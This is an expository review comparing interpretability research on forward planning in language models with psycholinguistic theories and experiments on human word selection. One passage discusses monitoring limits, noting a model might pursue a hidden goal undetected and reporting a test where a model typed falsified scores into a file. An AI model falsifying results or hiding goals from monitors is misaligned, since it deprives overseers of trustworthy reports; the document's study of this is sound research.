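# Do Language Models Plan a Category or an Exact Word? Tests Drawn from Theories of Lexical Selection

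## What it means for a model to commit to a word in advance

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. At each step it takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of Germany is", after which the network should predict "Berlin". A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Tokens often don't match whole words. For example, Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew" (*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, 2026).

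A language model only has to choose the next token, but some sentences seem to require it to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues naturally with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the following word, so a model that gets the article right has either guessed luckily or used some information about a noun it has not yet written. A forward commitment is information of this kind, which is present inside the model before an output and helps cause that output. It can fix more or less of what comes later. A model that writes "an" may be using the exact word "accountant", a vaguer notion of a financial job, or only an expectation that the next word will start with a vowel sound.

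### Where a commitment could sit, and how to look for it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in successive rounds called layers. Even a small model has a dozen or more. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. After the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the prediction. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that, within the layers, attention moves information between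 positions and multi-layer perceptrons process it at each position. Information travels only from earlier positions to later ones.

In the accountant sentence, the vector at "is" initially represents little more than the verb. Attention adds information from "financial records", and by the last layer the vector has to favor one article. If the model has already committed to the noun, that commitment must be in the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) at "is" or an earlier word.

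A feature is a direction in those activations that responds to one interpretable thing, such as accountancy. Researchers usually find features by training a dictionary, an auxiliary network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. A planning feature represents a word or sound that the model has not yet produced and helps cause the model to produce it. The name describes this role, so a planning feature need not be specific to planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that their *accountant* feature seemed simply to represent the word, in planning contexts and elsewhere.

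A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. A linear probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activation vector at one layer and position, and training sets *W* and *b*. If a probe at "is" can predict the coming noun, the activations there contain information about that noun. Interventions are needed to test whether later computation uses it.

Steering is one such intervention: the experimenter adds a multiple of some direction to *h* and lets the model continue. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) average the activations over prompts that call for one answer, subtract the average over prompts that call for another, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single position. Activation patching replaces activations instead of adding to them. For example, one could run the model on "Someone who studies living organisms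 is", which leads to "a biologist", and copy its activations at one position into the accountant run. If the output shifts toward biology, the patched activations carried information the output depended on. A patch at "is" in the last layer would tell us little, because the vector there already is the prediction of the article. Interventions at earlier layers and positions are more informative, and a position where such an intervention changes the planned output is a planning site.

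### Levels of specification

The accountant sentence allows at least seven answers to the question of what a commitment fixes.

| Level | What the commitment fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The sentence concerns money and work | Almost all of the wording |
| Semantic category | An occupation comes next | Which occupation |
| Concept | The person who keeps accounts | "Accountant" or "bookkeeper" |
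| Lemma | The noun "accountant" and its grammar | Its number and its sound |
| Inflected form | The singular, "accountant" and not "accountants" | In staged theories, its sound |
| Sound or spelling | An opening vowel, or the letters "acc" | Possibly the rest of the word |
| Exact tokens | The very string the model will print | Nothing about that word |

The lemma comes from theories that divide human word production into stages. It is a word's entry with its grammar and its link to meaning, but without its sound. A model may have nothing that corresponds to it. The top of the table is also less clear-cut than it looks, because a commitment can concern a whole response. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the representations of a prompt. According to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), these probes could predict the length of the response,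 the number of reasoning steps, and the choice of character in a story.

The article "an" helps with only some of these distinctions. Settling on the concept alone would not favor "an accountant" over "a bookkeeper", so reliable use of "an" suggests that the model has settled on something more specific. That need not be the whole word, because predicting only that the next word starts with a vowel would also produce "an", and "auditor" would fit equally well. A model firmly committed to "accountant" might also write "a", as in "a certified accountant". Among the planning features in this one example, Hanna and Ameisen list both an *accountant* feature and one that promotes "acc", the first letters of the word, so meaning and spelling can evidently be represented at the same time.

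"Abstract" has two senses here, so the table cannot be read as a single scale from abstract to concrete. In the first sense, a plan fixes a meaning and leaves the wording open. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation ran through features common to all three prompts, while separate features tracked the language and determined the output word. Anthropic's general account of the same research describes "a shared abstract space where meanings exist" before the model puts them into a particular language.

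In the second sense, a plan fixes a sound and leaves the meaning open. Maar and colleagues call a set of rhyming words a rhyme family. A model that has committed to the "-ight" family when it begins the second line of a couplet has ruled out most of the vocabulary, but it could still end the line on "night", "fight" or "light", whose meanings have little in common. The "-ight" words are a form category, whereas words for occupations are a semantic category. Neither is a more advanced stage of the other, and evidence that a model plans "abstractly" is of little use until we know which kind of category is meant.

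Whether a model appears to plan a category or a word also depends partly on the measuring tool. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) examined Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with two dictionaries. In the smaller one, of about 426,000 features, the usable features clustered into 35 rhyme groups. The larger one, with about 2.5 million, picked out 209 individual words. Since the model was the same, at least part of the difference between "it plans a rhyme" and "it plans a word" came from the dictionary. Other tools favor words by design. The method in *Verbalizable Representations* assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary, so a concept with no single-token name can show up only as its nearest neighbors. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) examines how far hidden states encode what is coming as words and how far as semantic or syntactic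 categories, but its method also produces a list of the ten top-ranked words or word pieces. If "accountant" tops such a list, the model could be planning either the word or the concept.

### Forward and backward planning

Suppose a model has read *n* tokens and has an internal representation of some token or concept *t*. Hanna and Ameisen call this "latent planning" only if the representation meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that it causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* > 1. The second, backward planning, is that it also causes the model to produce a context in which *t* is a fitting continuation. In the accountant sentence, the article is at *n* + 1 and the noun at *n* + 2, so the *accountant* representation meets the first condition if it causes the model to output the noun, and the second if it also causes the model to output "an".

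A model can represent a future word without that representation affecting the words that come before it. Hanna and Ameisen consider the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin by the time it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin". But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called.

Maar and colleagues divide the process at the same point, in somewhat looser terms. In forward planning, the model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of one or more later goal tokens. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. They add causation when they define *successful* planning, which requires that the representations play a causal part in producing the goal and that the intermediate tokens make the goal more likely. They call planning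 implicit when it stays in the hidden activations and explicit when the model writes its plan out.

A rhyme family is one of the "properties of goal tokens", so a model that commits only to "-ight" is planning forward by this definition. Hanna and Ameisen's "specific token or concept" sounds stricter, although in practice they too count control over the rhyme sound as forward planning. A third definition, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), requires that the future token be among the top *K* words a feature promotes, and that subtracting the feature's direction at an earlier position affect that token. Although this definition refers to a single token, a feature for a whole group of words would meet it as easily as a feature for one word, provided the token is in the top *K*. A positive result under any of the three definitions shows that the model planned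 something, but further work is needed to determine whether it planned a category or an exact word.

All three require more than predictability. Hanna and Ameisen explain why with the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many future tokens from its activations, because the activations identify the sequence and the sequence determines the rest. But the model doesn't need to represent 14 while it prints 6, or use such a representation to produce the 8. Measurements on real models are consistent with this concern. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well hidden states predict the next eight tokens of a model's written reasoning. Accuracy generally fell with distance, and predictions reached further ahead only on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, where one would expect this even without planning.

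A model may encode information about a particular later word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break of a couplet in the largest models of three open families, but patching the line break redirected the rhyme in only one, Gemma-3-27B. The other two relied on the rhyme word at the end of the first line. In those models, attention may have copied the rhyme to the line break without any later step reading it from there. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly gives three possible explanations for signals about paths a model could still take: the hidden state may encode relations in the environment, the model may have worked out the consequences, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the property by itself. More than one of these can be true.

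### The competing answers

One answer is that models commit to an exact word. The best-known evidence is a couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed in a study by Lindsey and colleagues. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. But one of the sample lines for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which looks more like the model had planned to name an animal than to use an exact word.

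Another possibility is that a category comes first and the word later. Staged theories describe human speakers this way, at least for meaning. Hanna and Ameisen saw something similar for sound in most of the couplets by the larger models of Qwen-3, an open family from Alibaba. Features for the rhyme sound carried over from the first line, and a particular word emerged only toward the end of the second.

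Several levels may also be active together. In the "grab it" couplet, features for the rhyme sound fed into features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the same line break, so a form category and two candidate words were active at once. *Internal Planning in Language Models* includes considering multiple possible continuations in its description of planning.

The remaining answer is that models mostly commit to very little. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies when predicting eight tokens ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned in the rest or the dictionary had missed the planned words. This answer may depend most on which models one studies. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion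 parameters, all far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. They also expect planning abilities to be piecemeal, in which case the answer could differ by task.

Whether a model commits to an exact word or a concept determines how useful its activations are for predicting or restricting what it writes. If it commits to an exact word, a monitor can flag the word before it appears and a filter can block it. If it commits to a concept, blocking "accountant" may only lead the model to change the article and write "a bookkeeper", which expresses the same idea. Hanna and Ameisen raise the more serious possibility that a model could work toward a hidden goal without writing anything that would alert a monitor. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the word "manipulation" was active internally while the model typed falsified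 scores into a file. An observer could have identified the kind of act from this reading, but not which numbers the model was about to type.

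## Theories of how speakers select a word

Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have long asked a similar question about speakers. When someone is about to name a picture of a sheep, how much of the word "sheep" have they prepared before they start to speak, and in what order did they prepare its parts? A fluent speaker produces two or three words a second from a vocabulary of at least 50,000, and makes only one or two errors per thousand words.

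Some researchers have studied word selection by collecting slips of the tongue, and others by timing people as they named pictures correctly. The two most influential computer models come from these separate traditions, so one mainly explains errors and the other mainly explains delays. Most researchers still accept that word retrieval has two steps, according to Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim in *Word Production*. The speaker first goes from a meaning to an abstract word unit, and then from that unit to a pronunciation. The theories disagree about whether the second step can begin before the first has finished, and whether sounds can influence the choice of word. One theory also denies that the abstract unit exists in the form the others propose.

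### The staged theory

*A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) describes word production as a series of stages in which information moves forward. A speaker can start to name a clear picture within about 600 milliseconds of seeing it, and on this theory several distinct operations happen in that time.

The process begins with conceptual preparation. After recognizing the animal, the speaker decides which concept to express, since "animal", "sheep" and "ewe" could all describe it. People usually prefer the middle level of generality, "sheep", but the choice depends on the listener and the conversation. A farmer sorting a flock might need "ewe". The result is a lexical concept, which is a concept that the language has a word for.

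The theory treats SHEEP as a single unit rather than a bundle of features such as "living" and "woolly". One reason is that the features of ANIMAL are a subset of the features of SHEEP, so a speaker who activated the whole bundle would meet the conditions for both words. The model would then need an extra mechanism to keep the speaker from saying "animal". Treating each concept as a single unit avoids this problem. SHEEP still passes some activation to related concepts such as GOAT and LLAMA.

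The next stage is lemma selection. Each active concept activates its lemma, so the lemmas for "sheep", "goat" and "llama" are all active to some degree, and the speaker selects one. The lemma for "sheep" specifies that the word is a noun and has a number setting that the speaker fills in as singular or plural. It contains nothing about how the word sounds. The word "sheep" illustrates this separation between grammar and sound, because speakers choose different number settings for one sheep and two sheep but say the same word.

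In this theory, a lemma activates its form only after the speaker has selected it, so the sounds of "goat" stay inactive even if it was a close competitor. The selected lemma and its number setting determine which morphemes, the smallest meaningful pieces of words, the speaker uses. "Goat" is one morpheme, "goats" is "goat" plus the plural ending, and "sheep" is one morpheme in both the singular and the plural. The speaker then retrieves the individual sounds, such as "sh", "ee" and "p" for "sheep", and assembles them into syllables from first to last.

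Assembly is a separate operation because a word's syllables depend on the neighboring words. In "they will select us", the final "t" of "select" starts a new syllable with "us", whereas in "they select me" it stays at the end of "select". If the lexicon stored "select" as two finished syllables, the speaker would have to take them apart to say "select us".

Finally, the speaker prepares the movements for each syllable and carries them out. Levelt and his co-workers suspect that people store movement plans for common syllables, since roughly 500 syllables make up about 80 percent of what English and Dutch speakers say. Speakers also monitor their speech, both spoken and internal, and can stop some errors before saying them aloud.

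In this theory, activation is feedforward only from lemmas to forms. It travels in both directions between concepts and lemmas, because speaking and understanding share those two levels. A speaker who has just selected "sheep" has therefore settled on a meaning and a grammatical entry but not yet on any of the sound, which corresponds to the lemma level in the table of the previous section.

### The ratio rule for selecting a lemma

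Levelt and colleagues built the core of the theory into a computer model called WEAVER++, which includes an exact rule for lemma selection. The model advances in small time steps. At each step, the chance of selecting a lemma equals its activation divided by the total activation of all competing lemmas:

P(select "sheep" at this step) = *a*(sheep) / [*a*(sheep) + *a*(goat) + *a*(llama) + …]

Suppose that "sheep" has an activation of 6, "goat" 3 and "llama" 1, and that no other lemma is active. These numbers are invented and held constant for simplicity, although activations in the model change over time. The total is 10, so the chance of selecting "sheep" at the first step is 6/10, or 0.6. The chance of selecting it at the second step is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and at the third 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. On average, selection takes 1/0.6 steps, or about 1.7.

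If the activation of "goat" rises from 3 to 5, the total becomes 12, the chance per step falls to 0.5, and the average wait grows to 2 steps. "Sheep" is as active as before, but stronger competition from "goat" slows its selection. If "goat" rose to 8, the chance would be 6/15, or 0.4, and the wait would be 2.5 steps.

WEAVER++ includes a checking mechanism that normally keeps a competitor from replacing the target, so competitors usually only delay naming. This suits a model meant to explain how long correct naming takes. The remaining 0.4 in the first case is therefore not the chance of saying "goat" or "llama" by mistake. If it were, speakers would misname sheep far more often than they do.

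Experimenters can strengthen a competitor by printing "goat" across the picture, which delays naming more than printing an unrelated word such as "chair". The ratio alone does not explain this difference, because if both words received the same extra activation when printed, the total activation and the delay would be the same. The staged account adds that "goat" receives activation from both the picture and the printed word, which makes it a stronger competitor than "chair". The explanation therefore depends more on how activation spreads through the network and which words count as competitors than on the ratio.

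Dell and colleagues call the idea that words compete for selection intuitive but still controversial, partly because rare distractor words slow naming more than common ones do. One would expect the opposite, since common words should be more active and so compete harder. Miozzo and Caramazza proposed that a distractor instead blocks naming until the speaker disposes of it, and that common words are easier to dispose of. Dell and colleagues also describe their own model, which reproduces interference between related words through competitive selection, and show that it can fit the data without competition.

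Softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, also divides each word's share by a total. But a language model samples a token from the resulting distribution every time, so strong competitors affect which token comes out but not how long the choice takes.

### Dell's interactive model

Gary Dell published the first computer model of word production in 1986 to explain the statistical pattern of speech errors. Like the staged theory, it has two steps, which Dell and O'Seaghdha (1992) describe in *Stages of Lexical Access in Language Production*: lemma access, which retrieves words as units of meaning and grammar, and phonological access, which fills in their forms. The two theories differ in what happens to activation during these steps.

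The network has three layers, for semantic features, words and speech sounds. A picture of a sheep activates features such as "animal", "woolly" and "lives on farms". These activate the word "sheep" strongly and words that share some of the features, such as "goat", more weakly. In a process called cascading, every active word immediately begins to activate its sounds, whether or not the speaker will end up choosing it. While "sheep" and "goat" are both still candidates, the sounds "sh" and "g" are therefore both somewhat active.

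The connections also run in reverse. Active sounds send activation back to every word that contains them, and words send it back to features. In another invented example, each connection passes on a tenth of the activation at its source, and "sheep" has an activation of 10. One step later, "sh", "ee" and "p" have each gained 1. A step after that, each sound returns 0.1 to every word that contains it, so "sheep" receives 0.3, "sheet" 0.2, "shark" 0.1 and "goat" nothing. (In the full model, activation also decays over time.) Feedback therefore strengthens the target most. "Sheet" gains little from its 0.2 because it gets no support from the picture's meaning. But "shark" is an animal, so it already has some activation from the features. Feedback makes it a more likely error than "crab", which is about as distant from "sheep" in meaning but sounds nothing like it.

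Dell's model selects the most active word when the sentence being built needs a noun, rather than using the ratio rule. The selected word then receives an extra jolt of activation, which starts the second step by making its sounds more active than the others. In the earlier example, where "goat" has risen to 8 while "sheep" stays at 6, WEAVER++ would probably produce a slow "sheep", but Dell's model would produce "goat". If "goat" were at 5, Dell's model would produce "sheep" at the usual time, because competitors don't affect the timing.

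The jolt keeps this a two-step model even though activation flows everywhere. Dell and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. If the steps are modular, each one activates only its own kind of information. If there is cascading, word forms can become active before lemma access has finished. If there is feedback as well, forms can also influence which lemma the speaker selects, and the system is interactive. One could therefore accept cascading but reject feedback. Dell and O'Seaghdha tried to reconcile the modular and interactive views. They attributed word production's modularity to the separate rule systems of language, which leaves activation free to move in both directions within the network of words.

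Feedback has been the harder part to defend. In a 1991 reply to Dell and O'Seaghdha, Levelt, Havinga and colleagues questioned what purpose feedback could serve besides causing speech errors. One suggestion was that people use the same network to understand words, which would require connections from sound to meaning anyway. But many people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, recognize spoken words well and still have trouble assembling their sounds. Dell and his co-workers rejected a single shared network for this reason. They proposed instead that feedback favors words whose forms are easy to retrieve, so that a speaker doesn't choose a word and then get stuck on its pronunciation.

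The staged theory explains "shark"-type errors without feedback by proposing that speakers who monitor their inner speech are more likely to miss a wrong word if it resembles the right one. Dell and colleagues reply that such a monitor also uses information about sounds to decide what happens at the level of words. Production is not strictly top-down on either account, although only Dell's model lets sound affect the original choice of word.

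That difference matters for rhyme because all of these theories go from meaning to sound, while a poet completing a couplet knows the sound of the last word before its meaning. In Dell's network, an active "-ight" would activate "night", "light" and every other word that contains it, and the meaning of the line could then determine which one is selected. The staged theory has no path from forms to lemmas within production, so a speaker looking for a rhyme would presumably have to use the comprehension system.

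### Caramazza's independent network

Dell's model and the staged theory both assume that a speaker reaches a word's sounds only through a lemma that is neutral between speech and writing. Caramazza and Miozzo (1997) challenged this assumption, and Caramazza (1997), in *How Many Levels of Processing Are There in Lexical Access?*, argues that no such unit is necessary. His alternative, the independent network, still has two stages. A speaker first selects a word that belongs to either speech or writing and is linked to its meaning and grammar, and then retrieves its sounds or letters.

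The meaning of "sheep" directly activates a spoken word and, separately, a written word, without first activating a word shared by speech and writing. Someone naming a picture of a sheep aloud selects the spoken word, which connects to the grammatical information that it is a noun and to the sounds "sh", "ee" and "p". Someone writing a caption selects the written word, which has its own connections to grammar and to the letters.

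Differences in terminology can make the disagreement look larger than it is. Caramazza calls the unit selected in the first stage a lexeme, while the staged theorists use "lexeme" for what this reference calls the word form. Roelofs, Meyer and Levelt (1998), in *A case for the lemma/lexeme distinction in models of speaking*, point out that both sides accept a unit with links to meaning and grammar, which they would call a lemma. The two sides disagree about whether a word has an entry with meaning and grammar that exists independently of its form, and whether a further unit for the form then comes between that entry and the individual sounds.

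Much of Caramazza's evidence comes from people with brain damage. Some patients can say verbs but not write them, or write them but not say them, although they understand the same verbs in both forms. If speech and writing shared one set of lemmas, damage to the lemmas for verbs should impair both. Some patients lose only one of two words that sound the same, such as the verb "watch" but not the noun, and again only in speech or only in writing. They seem to know what the lost word means, and they can produce its sounds, because they still say the other "watch". The fault must therefore be somewhere between meaning and sound, and it is specific to one modality.

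Errors of meaning support the same conclusion. Some patients call a cat a "dog" in speech but name it correctly in writing, and others do the reverse. A patient may also say "dog" and write "horse" for the same picture. If the error occurred in selecting a modality-neutral lemma, we would expect the same wrong word in speech and writing. *Deficits in lexical and semantic processing* (Shelton and Caramazza, 1999) reviews this literature and concludes that knowledge of meaning, knowledge of sound and knowledge of spelling are separate from one another.

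Caramazza and Miozzo studied speakers who had a word on the tip of the tongue. Knowing the word's grammatical gender did not make them more likely to know something about its sound. They took this as evidence against any model in which speakers must retrieve a word's grammatical features before they can retrieve its sound.

### The defence of the lemma

Roelofs and colleagues reply that their theory covers only speaking, then extend it to writing. Suppose "sheep" has a single lemma, with one link to a spoken form and another to a written form. Damage to the spoken links for verbs would leave a patient able to write verbs but not say them, and damage to a single link could stop a patient from saying one "watch" but not from writing it. The extended theory also explains the mismatched errors. A patient who selects the lemma for "cat" but can't reach its spoken form may say a related word instead.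 The choice of word is random, so it may differ from the one the patient writes.

These replies show that the patient data are compatible with a neutral lemma, but they don't provide evidence for one. With the extension, researchers can attribute damage to whichever links the data require. Roelofs and colleagues grant that separate lemmas for speech and writing would explain the same observations, but they prefer a single set because it is simpler.

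The theory's account of gender distinguishes activating information from selecting it. A Dutch speaker must select the gender of "tafel" (table) to say "de groene tafel" (the green table), because the gender determines the article. To say "tafel" alone, the speaker selects the lemma and goes on to the form, while the gender becomes active but isn't selected. The theory therefore requires speakers to select the lemma, but not the gender, before they retrieve the sound, so someone searching for a word may retrieve either its gender or its sound without the other.

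Supporters of the staged theory cite homophones as positive evidence. "Ewe" is a rare word that sounds the same as "you", one of the most common. In the staged theory, the two have different lemmas but share one form, and a form becomes easier to retrieve the more often people use it. "Ewe" should therefore benefit from all the times people say "you". Jescheniak and Levelt (1994) found this pattern: speakers produced rare homophones as fast as common words. In Caramazza's network, "ewe" and "you" are separate units that share only their individual sounds. If frequency affects access to the units, "ewe" should be slow. If it affects access to the sounds, the frequency of the sounds should matter rather than that of the word, but common words keep their advantage even when experimenters match the sounds and syllables.

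Another argument concerns words with several parts. "Give up" takes one object, whereas "give" takes two (a gift and a recipient), so they need different grammatical entries. Yet how quickly Dutch speakers produce such combinations depends on how common the verb is by itself, even when the combinations are equally common. This makes sense if "give" and "give up" have different lemmas but share the morpheme "give". Roelofs and colleagues also cite speech errors in which two nouns swap places but the plural ending stays in its original position, and brain recordings that suggest speakers retrieve a noun's gender before its first sound. They object that Caramazza's proposal has no account of morphemes.

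They concede a point that weakens a common argument for lemmas. Experiments had shown that a word's meaning becomes active before its sound, but a single word unit connected directly to its sounds would produce the same order. The homophone and morpheme arguments are stronger, because they require something that two words can share while differing in grammar. But Caramazza's model was at a disadvantage because, according to Roelofs (2003), it had not been implemented as a computer program, unlike Dell's model and WEAVER++. Its opponents therefore had to work out for themselves where an effect of word frequency might arise, and a defender could add a mechanism they hadn't considered.

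### Later models

*A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (Kröger, 2026) keeps the sequence from concept to lemma to form and builds it from simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses. The lexicon contains 613 entries, and producing a word takes 199,400 neurons. Retrieval includes a winner-take-all competition, in which the strongest candidate suppresses the rest. Kröger tested the model on eight German words, and it retrieved each one correctly from the 613 entries.

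Concepts in Kröger's model resemble each other when they have something in common, as "Tasse" (cup) and "Kanne" (jug) do because both are associated with handles. The lemmas are random vectors with no systematic resemblance, and they don't yet contain any grammar. They only identify the word, so "lemma" means much less here than it did for Levelt or Dell. Kröger specified the connections in advance instead of having the model learn them, so the simulation shows that neurons could carry out the sequence but is not evidence that they do.

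Other researchers doubt that a word's meaning, grammar and sound become active in sequence. *Language Production and Prediction in a Parallel Activation Model* notes that staged, cascaded and interactive accounts all place them in roughly that order, tens or hundreds of milliseconds apart. The paper sets out an alternative in which they become active in parallel.

### What the theories predict

The table compares the original three theories. It treats the independent network as a cascading model, as *Language Production and Prediction in a Parallel Activation Model* does.

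| Theory | Is the form available before selection? | Do unselected words activate their sounds? | Can a speaker know the grammar without the sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged theory | No | No | Yes, once the speaker has selected the lemma |
| Interactive model | Yes, partly | Yes, and the sounds can then affect the choice | Yes, though some of the sounds will usually be active |
| Independent network | Yes, partly; the selected unit itself already belongs to speech or writing | Yes | Yes, and either can come first |

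The middle column most clearly distinguishes the staged theory from the others. Evidence that speakers who select "sheep" over "goat" still activate the "g" of "goat" would count against the staged theory. Dell and colleagues report general agreement that some cascading occurs, largely because speakers who name a couch also activate the sounds of "sofa". Levelt suggested that people occasionally select both lemmas when two words fit equally well, which would limit the exception to near-synonyms, so the sounds of "goat" would remain inactive. Mascelloni and colleagues (2021) considered the flow of information between the two steps still unclear after four decades of research.

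All three theories have a "yes" in the last column, so it doesn't help distinguish them. A speaker who knows that a word is feminine but can't say it fits any of them. The reverse case, a speaker who knows some of the sound but not the gender, doesn't distinguish them either, because the staged theory also allows it. A more informative test is whether speakers naming pictures at normal speed retrieve a word's grammar before its sound, even when the task would reward the opposite order. Roelofs and colleagues cite brain recordings from a test of this kind. They take a fixed order as support for the staged theory, since nothing in the independent network requires one.

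## Experiments that separated meaning, grammar and sound in speakers

When someone names a sheep without trouble, they seem to retrieve the word's meaning, grammar and sound at the same time. To test whether this is so, researchers have had to disrupt retrieval or observe it partway through. They have distracted people who were naming pictures, asked speakers about words they couldn't quite recall, recorded brain activity just before speech, and analyzed speakers' mistakes.

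### Distractors that slow naming and distractors that speed it

In a picture-word interference experiment, people name pictures as fast as they can while trying to ignore a distractor word they see or hear. The distractor can affect a step in word production only if it arrives before that step is over. Researchers can therefore estimate when each step happens by varying when the distractor starts.

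Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt (1990), in *Exploring the Time Course of Lexical Access in Language Production*, had 48 students at Nijmegen University name 16 line drawings while hearing distractors through headphones. When the drawing showed a crocodile ("krokodil" in Dutch), the distractor might be "nijlpaard" (hippopotamus), which is related in meaning; "krokus" (crocus), which begins with the same sounds; or "muur" (wall), which is unrelated. The table gives average naming times in milliseconds.

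| Start of the distractor | Unrelated | Related in meaning | Related in sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms before the picture | 629 | 668 | 629 |
| Together with the picture | 656 | 668 | 609 |
| 150 ms after the picture | 609 | 614 | 547 |

At the earliest timing, distractors with a related meaning slowed naming by 39 ms compared with unrelated ones, while similar-sounding distractors made no difference. When the distractor and picture started together, the meaning effect shrank to 12 ms and was not statistically significant, but similar-sounding distractors sped naming by 47 ms. At the latest timing, they sped it by 62 ms. Schriefers and colleagues concluded that only the word's meaning is active during one period, and only its form during the next.

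The researchers suggested that a distractor similar in meaning slows naming because speakers select a lemma as a whole, so similar lemmas compete. In their account, a distractor similar in sound speeds naming because speakers assemble a word form from separate sounds, and hearing "krokus" already activates some of the sounds of "krokodil". Competitors apparently have to be real alternatives. In an earlier version of the experiment, words that people associate with the object, some of them abstract, caused no extra delay at any of six timings. The researchers therefore switched to members of the same category, such as a second animal for the crocodile.

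The early delay could also have come from recognizing the crocodile rather than from finding its name. To check this, the researchers showed 20 students pictures and had them press a button to indicate whether they had seen each one before. The students heard the same distractors 150 ms before each picture, and took 640 ms to respond when the word was related and 645 ms when it was unrelated. The delay disappeared when the students didn't have to name the pictures, so it seems to arise in retrieving words.

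The evidence for two separate periods is weaker than the evidence for their order. The experiment sampled only three moments, 150 ms apart, so a short overlap could have fallen between them. Schriefers and colleagues also acknowledged that an interactive network like Dell's might produce the same pattern if activation spread and faded at suitable rates. *Writing words from pictures* reports that results have varied across experiments on when similar-sounding distractors begin to help. If they help early, the period when only meaning is active is shorter.

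A more basic objection is that the delay may have nothing to do with choosing a lemma. Mahon, Costa and colleagues (2007) argued that people who hear or read a word automatically prepare to say it, and must clear that response before they can say anything else. On this response-exclusion account, "hippopotamus" takes longer to reject than "wall" when the picture shows an animal, because it could plausibly be the picture's name. As evidence, they found that people named a horse faster with the distractor "zebra" than with "whale". If lemmas compete, "zebra" should have slowed them more, since it is closer in meaning to "horse".

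The button-press experiment doesn't rule out the response-exclusion account, because someone who only presses a button has no spoken response to clear. The timing is more of a problem, because the only reliable delay came when speakers heard "hippopotamus" 150 ms before the picture, which gave them extra time to reject it. If the account is right, the delay can't be used to tell when speakers select a lemma. The help from similar sounds would still indicate when they assemble the word's form, but there would be no reliable time for lemma selection to compare it with.

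### Do speakers activate the sounds of words they don't say?

If activation cascades, someone about to say "sheep" should also activate some of the sounds of "goat", whereas the staged theory of Levelt and colleagues predicts that they won't. *Lexical Access in Speech Production* (Levelt, 1993) describes two experiments, published by Levelt's group in 1991, that tested this and related predictions.

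Participants named a long series of pictures. Shortly after some of the pictures appeared, they heard either a real word or an invented one such as "sef", and pressed a button to indicate which it was. Naming a picture at the same time slows this decision, especially if the word heard resembles the one the speaker is preparing. For a picture of a sheep, the experimenters could play "wool" to test whether the word's meaning was active, "sheet" to test whether its sound was active, or "house" for comparison.

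In the first experiment, 192 people heard these words about 73, 373 or 673 ms after the picture. "Wool" caused extra delay only at the earliest moment. This counted against Dell's model, in which sounds send activation back to words, so meaning should have become active again later. But "sheet" caused extra delay both at the earliest moment and later, which seems to count against a theory in which sound becomes active only later.

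Levelt's group replied with a mathematical model in which form retrieval never starts before lemma selection ends. The duration of each stage varies randomly from trial to trial, following an exponential distribution. When the speaker selects the lemma quickly, form retrieval can begin while the listener is still processing "sheet". The two stages therefore appear to overlap when results are averaged over thousands of trials, although they never overlap on any single trial. The model fitted the data with no remaining statistical discrepancy. However, the group estimated the rates and the strength of interference from the same data, so the fit shows only that a strict sequence is possible.

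The second experiment was a more direct test. It used only the 73 ms timing and replaced "sheet" with "goal", which sounds like the unselected "goat". The figures below are the increases in decision time caused by naming a picture at the same time.

| Word heard while naming a sheep | Increase (ms) | Unrelated word (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| "sheet", sounds like the target (first experiment) | 329 | 241 |
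| "goat", related in meaning (second experiment) | 362 | 256 |
| "goal", sounds like a related word (second experiment) | 254 | 256 |

"Goat" was clearly affected, but "goal" behaved like any unrelated word. Levelt took this to mean that speakers retrieve the sounds of the selected word only.

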